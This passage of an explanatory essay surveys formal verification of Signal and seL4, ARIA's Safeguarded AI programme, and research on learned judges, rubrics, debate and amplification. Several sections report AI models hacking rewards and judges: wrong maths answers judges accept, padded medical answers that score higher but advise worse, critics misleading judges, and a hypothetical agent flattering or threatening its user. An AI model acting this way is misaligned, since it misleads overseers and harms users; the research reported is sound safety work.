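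The protection against quantum computers is also only partly proved. One set of theorems shows that the handshake stays secret from a future quantum attacker if the encryption algorithms are perfect. The theorems with more realistic assumptions cover only attacks by conventional computers. The researchers proved that adding the quantum-resistant part of the ratchet doesn't weaken the older Double Ratchet, but they didn't prove that it gives the extra protection its designers intended.

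The result doesn't automatically apply to other apps. The researchers expect it to hold for Signal's phone apps if they run the same protocol code unchanged. WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol too, but Antipov cites a 2026 study that found differences between libsignal and WhatsApp's web version.

By mid-November no other group appeared to have reproduced the work, though DeepMind has published the proofs. The Beneficial AI Foundation is running a separate project, Signal Shot, which aims to verify Signal's protocols and code in Lean and then connect the two. That could provide an independent check on the specification as well as the proof. Google described the method as computationally demanding, which may limit its wider use, and Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" before it could cover all software, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*.

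### Full goals and constraints

A messaging program that never sent anything would satisfy all of Signal's secrecy properties, because an attacker can't read or forge messages in a conversation that never takes place. Ganglani (2026) makes the related point in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* that the proof doesn't rule out crashes.

A full goal states the whole task, so meeting it is enough for success. A constraint rules out some failures, so meeting it is necessary but not enough:

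$$\text{full goal: passing} \Rightarrow \text{success} \qquad\qquad \text{constraint: success} \Rightarrow \text{passing}$$

For a program that sorts a list, a full goal is that the output contains exactly the same items in increasing order. "Never lose an item" is a constraint, since a program that returns the list unsorted also meets it. Checkmate is a full goal in chess. The Signal theorems are constraints on a messaging program, but proving them was a full goal for DeepMind's agents because an accepted proof completed their task.

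A constraint can be useful even when nobody knows the constrained program's goal. An operating system's kernel controls what other programs can access, and researchers have spent years verifying a small one called seL4. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports a proof that, on 64-bit ARM processors, the kernel stops an application from obtaining information without authorisation. Under the proof's assumptions, this holds for any application running on the kernel, including an AI agent whose learned objective nobody can read.

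But people still have to decide what to authorise. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, mistaken settings gave Claude models internet access, and a verified kernel would have correctly enforced those settings.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the world. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their proposal has three parts:

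- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't

In the Signal project, the descriptions of the processor and the attacker serve as a world model, the security properties are the specification, and Lean is the verifier.

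Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in powerful AI. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without human intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only in similar conditions, and those might change if other drivers got used to such cars and became more aggressive around them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

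A safety specification of this kind is a constraint and doesn't give the system a task. A delivery robot forbidden to hurt anyone, for example, could comply by never moving. Its task has to come from elsewhere, such as a written cost function or a language model with no readable goal. The proposal therefore differs from the argument that starts from AlphaZero, because it offers people a readable account of what a system must not do, whether or not they can read its goal.

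### A proof about a robot and the people near it

Suppose a warehouse robot must never be moving when it touches a person. Predicting where each person will walk is difficult, but the world model doesn't have to do it. It could assume only that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second. If the robot takes half a second and 0.3 metres to stop, it must start braking when a person is still at least this far away:

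$$2 \times 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.3 \text{ metres}$$

The result holds for every path that people could take at or below that speed. Dalrymple and colleagues call this conservative over-approximation, because the model allows for more possibilities than will occur. This partly answers the objection that nobody can predict the world exactly.

But conservative assumptions make the robot less useful. With a margin of 1.3 metres, it can't pass someone in an aisle 2 metres wide. If the model allows for people running at 5 metres per second, the margin grows to 2.8 metres. The proof also covers only the dangers in the specification, so it doesn't rule out a box falling off the robot and hitting someone.

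This method seems much less promising for an AI that gives political advice or negotiates contracts. Physics limits how fast people can move, but nobody knows a comparable limit on how advice might affect a society. A model that covered every plausible reaction would probably rule out almost all useful advice.

Harm is hard to define too. Touching a person while moving is easy to specify, but a robot might also cause harm by blocking a corridor and delaying a nurse. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, although theoretical proposals exist. They suggest defining harm for a particular setting or using several specifications at once. They also allow learned specifications, which lack some of the advantage of human-written rules.

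### When the model may be wrong

A proof can't guarantee that its world model is right. If people can estimate the chance that the model is wrong in some important way, they can include it in the overall risk:

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; P(\text{harm} \mid \text{model right}) + P(\text{model wrong})$$

Suppose the verifier shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. The guaranteed bound on the overall risk is then about 1%. Proving a bound ten times lower would barely change that, so the effort should go into improving the model. The 1% chance that the model is wrong is also a human judgement, which the verifier can't check.

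Dalrymple and colleagues propose using several world models where people are uncertain. If three plausible models give risk bounds of one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, a cautious designer would use the highest, one in 1,000. This protects against relying on a single optimistic model, but not against a danger that all three leave out.

A system can also check its model while it runs. If sensors in the warehouse detect someone moving at 4 metres per second, the assumption behind the proof has failed, and the robot can stop or hand over to a simpler backup controller. If such checks caught nine out of ten serious modelling errors in time, the bound in the example would fall from about 1% to about 0.1%. They would help less with errors that show no sign before an accident.

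### How ARIA narrowed its plans

The largest effort to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its budget as £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical businesses under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that first verifies the AI's actions. Possible uses included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials.

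The programme has changed direction twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had cancelled plans to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the work because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that part of the programme to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. General-purpose models also overtook DeepMind's AlphaProof.

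The second change came under Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple and had co-written the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new programme thesis from May 2026, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann points to an earlier American military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects on proofs for widely used software and hardware, including systems that contain AI agents and code that runs on Android devices.

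ARIA doesn't appear to have announced a finished system with such a guarantee by late 2026. The best result so far in the programme's chosen field is DeepMind's work on Signal, which was done outside the programme. Cryptography suits the method unusually well, because a processor's instructions have exact descriptions and experts have spent decades refining definitions of secrecy.

Physical systems are harder, and Ammann doubts that anyone can find a conventional proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. One alternative is to have AI search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check. Suppose a controller halves a grid's deviation $x$ from its proper frequency every second. The function $V(x) = x^2$ then falls to a quarter of its value each second, so it certifies that the deviation shrinks towards zero. For a neural controller, a second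 network could propose a suitable $V$, as the learned proposer does with proofs in AlphaProof, and a checker would confirm that $V$ always falls. If the model of the grid is accurate, the checker would reject a faulty $V$, so the second network's mistakes would not cause a blackout.

As AI does more of the proof work, people's trust in the results depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions and missing cases. Ammann lists as an open question how much the programme's approach still depends on AI agents being aligned and reliable. AI models helped write the specifications for Signal, and a model that left out an important condition, by accident or otherwise, could produce a weaker theorem with a valid proof.

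## When a learned judge takes the place of the checker

Secrecy has an exact definition, but nobody has a comparable one for good medical advice or a helpful answer. For tasks like these, developers usually replace the checker with a learned judge, a model that scores outputs. They can use its score as the reward in training or to choose among several outputs.

### Too much of a good score

For years the usual judge was a reward model. People compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer, and a network learns to give higher scores to the preferred ones. Training then adjusts a language model so that its responses score higher.

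Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimisation against a learned judge goes too far. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion weights as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of responses, then optimised responses against a small model and tracked the scores from both models.

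The small model's score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. One way to optimise is to sample $n$ responses and keep the one with the highest score. The true score then followed the first of these curves, and under reinforcement learning it followed the second:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the responses have moved from the ones the model originally gave. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the true score under the first formula peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. It falls back to its starting value at $d = 4$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 24 million. Gao and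 colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better true scores. The optimiser's curse, which also affects KataGo's search, can't fully explain why true scores fell as selection became stricter. If the small reward models' errors were independent and bell-shaped, the chosen response would be worse than its score suggested, but stricter selection would still improve it on average. The errors therefore can't have been both independent and bell-shaped.

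### Wrong answers that a judge accepts

Many newer judges are general-purpose language models that read a response and decide whether it is right. To measure how easily a model learns to exploit such a judge, researchers can train the model on school maths problems and hide the correct answers from the judge.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on their own verdicts. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other companies' model families accepted many of the same mistakes, and a panel of judges from three families accepted 55% of them. This is an extreme case, because the set-up suppressed the models' reasoning.

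In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models against various judges, in 12 pairings. No pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points, although the judges accepted more and more answers in every pairing where Wang recorded this. When the reward depended on the correct answer instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points. The smaller one made no detectable gain even then, so its lack of progress can't be blamed on the judges.

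Many of the wrong answers looked reasonable. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest of the main judges accepted the answer. Larger judges were harder to exploit than smaller ones from the same family. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% against the smallest of its judges.

### Rubrics and the price of each point

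A rubric divides quality into written criteria. For each criterion $i$, a model decides whether the response meets it ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = 0$), and the reward is usually a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that training on checkable answers is a special case of training on rubrics, where the rubric has a single criterion that a program can test. Like a written goal, a rubric has the advantage that people can read it and change individual lines.

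But an average lets a response make up for a serious omission with easy points. Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever, and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is to say clearly when the baby needs urgent care. An answer that meets every criterion except this one scores 0.9, while an answer that meets this one and four others scores 0.5.

Models learn to collect these easy points during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training a model on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, written by doctors and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was almost 11,000 characters long and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

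A model applied the doctors' criteria, so these figures could reflect its biases. But when two models compared the answers without a rubric, they also chose the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of cases.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. Adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then grouped the criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, and added conditions that would void a group. Training on this version raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8 and brought the rubric score to 35.0. The untrained model still did much better on the doctors' criteria.

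The judge can also misapply a good criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the points a model newly gained during training were unanimously rejected by three stronger judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine as training went on. On the untrained model's answers, the same judge had wrongly credited only about 10% of criteria. A judge's ordinary error rate can therefore be a poor guide to its reliability once a model trains against it.

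With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Even then, judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes in applying a rubric, but it can't correct for criteria the rubric leaves out.

### Training a judge of written proofs

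Proofs in ordinary language are the best test of learned judges, because no program can check them directly but experts usually agree on whether they are right. Untrained judges tend to be lenient. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that judges often gave a university-level proof a passing or overly generous mark even after describing a serious flaw in it.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a judge to grade proofs. Experts gave sample proofs a score $s$ of 0 for a fatal flaw, 0.5 for minor errors or 1 for a complete proof. The judge had to list any problems and predict the score, and its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ was its prediction. A judge could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the problems. DeepSeek therefore trained a second judge to check whether the listed problems were real, and multiplied the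 first judge's reward by the second judge's score.

The main model then trained to write proofs that the judge would score highly. It also had to assess its own work, and 24% of its reward depended on that assessment. When it submitted a fatally flawed proof, it could earn 0.24 by honestly describing the flaw, but it earned nothing if it claimed the proof was complete.

As the proofs improved, the judge needed harder examples. In the last two rounds of training, no human labelled these examples. The judge examined each proof many times, the checking procedure tested its objections, and a proof counted as correct if no objection was confirmed. Shao and colleagues report that these automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements. This training loop resembles AlphaZero's, except that AlphaZero's labels came from finished games.

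For hard problems, the system kept a pool of proofs and revised the best ones until one passed all 64 of its checks or the budget ran out. Human experts marked the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. If each check had a 90% chance of missing a flaw, and the misses were independent, the flaw would survive all 64 checks only about 0.1% of the time, but a flaw that the judge can never detect would survive every time, like KataGo's error about rings.

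*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring a unanimous vote made a pass more trustworthy but recognised fewer of the valid proofs than a majority vote did. The best cheap judges agreed with the reference pass/fail grades as well as frontier models did, at 1–10% of the cost.

### How many wrong proofs get through?

The best error rates come from OSVerify, the system in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026). It rests on the idea that confirming an error is easier than finding one. One model looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in its halves and quarters. Another judges each suspected error separately, 16 times, as imaginary, minor or serious. OSVerify rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts for any one error passes a threshold.

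The table shows the share of invalid proofs rejected when the threshold rejects at most 5% of valid proofs. "Voting" means the same model judged the whole proof 16 times.

| Proofs | Invalid proofs in the test | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 58 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify, a set marked step by step | 163 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
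| Research problems | 59 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Even the best version accepted more than a third of the invalid research proofs. The researchers deliberately chose weak models to imitate problems beyond a judge's ability, so current frontier models would probably do better. But they picked the thresholds using the same proofs they tested on, which makes all the methods look better than they are.

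An error rate like this matters most when correct proofs are rare. If a share $p$ of the submitted proofs is valid, the number that experts must read for each valid one they receive is

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1 - \text{share of invalid proofs rejected})}{p\,(1 - \text{share of valid proofs rejected})}$$

If one proof in a hundred is valid, the last column's figure for research problems means that experts would have to read about 40 proofs that pass OSVerify to find a valid one, compared with about 68 under voting. OSVerify saves experts a lot of work, but a proof that passes is still very likely to be wrong. Lean would have rejected all the invalid proofs if somebody had translated them into Lean.

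Using frontier models, OSVerify reviewed 11 of OpenAI's preprints and found a mathematical mistake in each. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived correction. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, also reports that it found a proof-breaking error in an AI-assisted manuscript on a conjecture, after three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex had found nothing. These cases show that the earlier reviews missed real errors, but they don't give an error rate for OSVerify, because its developers selected the cases and nobody knows what it missed.

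### AlphaGo Zero's loop without a winner

A judge weaker than the model it judges will probably miss more and more. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, suggested a way round this in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first posted in 2017. Christiano proposed keeping the loop in which a network learns to copy its own search, but replacing the search with a longer process of thought, called amplification.

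Suppose a person wants to decide whether a town should build a flood barrier. They could ask an AI assistant how often the river floods, what the barrier would cost and what the alternatives are, then combine the answers. The assistant then learns through training to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person can ask the improved assistant harder questions.

In this loop, the human's judgement, with the assistant's help, provides the target instead of a win condition. The hope is that each round makes the assistant more capable without changing what it is trying to do. Christiano accepted in a comment that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded", since a simulated game always has a winner even if both sides play badly.

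Without a checker, mistakes can build up. If an answer depends on ten smaller ones, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten will be right about 60% of the time. If a harder question depends on ten such answers, the chance that all of them are right is below 1%. People could catch some mistakes, and many questions don't need every part to be right. The LEAP prover also divides theorems into parts, but Lean checks that the parts together imply the theorem.

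Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, got the loop to work on five algorithmic tasks, with a simple program in place of the person. These tasks were much simpler than a problem like flood barriers. Commenters on the 2017 proposal also doubted that it would be competitive. One of them, Ofer, gave only a 10% chance that an aligned agent of this kind would take at most five times as long to build as an ordinary one. Christiano had been more hopeful, giving the basic strategy perhaps a 50% chance of eventually working for state-of-the-art agents of one common type.

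### Debate: winning by convincing the judge

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. It is a contest, like the games AlphaZero plays, but the judge decides who wins instead of the rules of a game. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several in which judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that many such experiments gave the debaters a text the judge couldn't see, and that debate's advantage was smaller in maths, coding and logic. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human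 judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate. Among the AI judges, one model's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while another's fell from 85% to 79%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Those experiments tested judgement rather than training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). In the debate version, the model also learned to criticise its own solutions. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured a solution, the model received a reward of 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic.

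With the judge alone, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. With debate, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with a program that checked the final answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because in a task without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

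The result depended on limiting each criticism to 150 words. In early trials without this limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won nearly every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably what happens by default. They also discuss a separate experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training raised accuracy but also taught the critic to mislead the judge. The rule for winning a debate is as easy to read as the rule for checkmate, but it defines winning by the judge's opinion.

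### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, propose relying less on human judgement. They argue that people who rate an action without seeing its results can't reward a strategy they underestimate. They propose that agents learn instead from grounded signals, meaning measurable consequences such as exam results, energy use or a person's heart rate.

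The user would still guide the agent. If someone asks for help getting fitter, a network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust the combination when the user seems dissatisfied. Silver and Sutton suggest that people could gradually correct a bad reward this way, without specifying everything perfectly at the start.

Steven Byrnes, who raised a similar objection to LeCun's design, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that nobody has described a reward of this kind that would give a highly capable agent a safe motive. A fitness agent could improve its readings by getting someone fitter to wear the sensor, and raise the user's reported satisfaction through flattery or threats. Measuring real consequences makes a signal harder to fake, but the signal is still different from what the user wanted. Byrnes doesn't think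 the problem is impossible, since innate drives lead most people to care about others, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to write the equivalent for a machine.

The disagreement is largely about whether people would notice a bad reward in time to fix it. The medical rubric experiment supports both sides. The researchers found the problem and partly fixed it, but only because they had a second set of criteria not used in training. The score that researchers normally report in such work had gone up, so it did not reveal the problem.

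### Planning to please a judge

In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Alex Turner makes a different objection, to agents that search for plans a judge will rate highly, as LeCun's planner would. Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about coming up with plans she would rate highly. For the second child, a plan that fools her is a complete success. However good the judge is, this second design gives the agent a reason to use its intelligence to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Turner would rather train agents that care about the result itself, because such an agent has a reason to avoid fooling its own judgement.

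AlphaProof has the structure Turner warns about, since it searches for whatever Lean will accept. This is safe as long as Lean never accepts a false proof. The warning applies much more strongly to a learned judge, and the best-of-$n$ experiments by Gao and colleagues are a simple example.

Still, removing the judge from the finished agent wouldn't be enough. True quality also fell under reinforcement learning, even though the trained model answered without searching against a judge. Turner's alternative needs a way to produce an agent that cares about the right thing and to confirm that it does, and nobody can yet read a motive from a network's weights reliably enough to confirm it.

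### Is the gap widening?

If checkers give a dependable reward and judges don't, AI should improve faster on tasks that have checkers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

Experiments that compare the two kinds of reward directly do show a gap. In the debate study, the same model on the same problems did about five points better at the peak with an answer checker than with a judge, and the difference grew as training continued. Wang's larger model improved only with the true answers. But both studies used maths, where a checker exists and was withheld, so results might differ on tasks that never had one.

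Results also vary widely among open-ended tasks. The rubric method that made medical answers worse improved writing, and two judges working without a rubric preferred the trained model's work almost every time. At the same model size, its score on one writing test rose from 49.2 to 64.6. Models did the scoring and may be biased toward the same style, but such a large gain is hard to reconcile with a simple divide between checkable and open-ended tasks.

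It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because each of these experiments compares methods at one time. The gap has narrowed for written proofs, at least. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it could not train a good judge of partial answers, and by November its judge of finished proofs was good enough to train a model to gold-medal standard. Proofs may be unusually easy to judge, since a single confirmed error can be enough to reject one. To test the trend fairly for medical advice, doctors would need to mark answers from successive generations of models, using criteria that none of those models had trained on.
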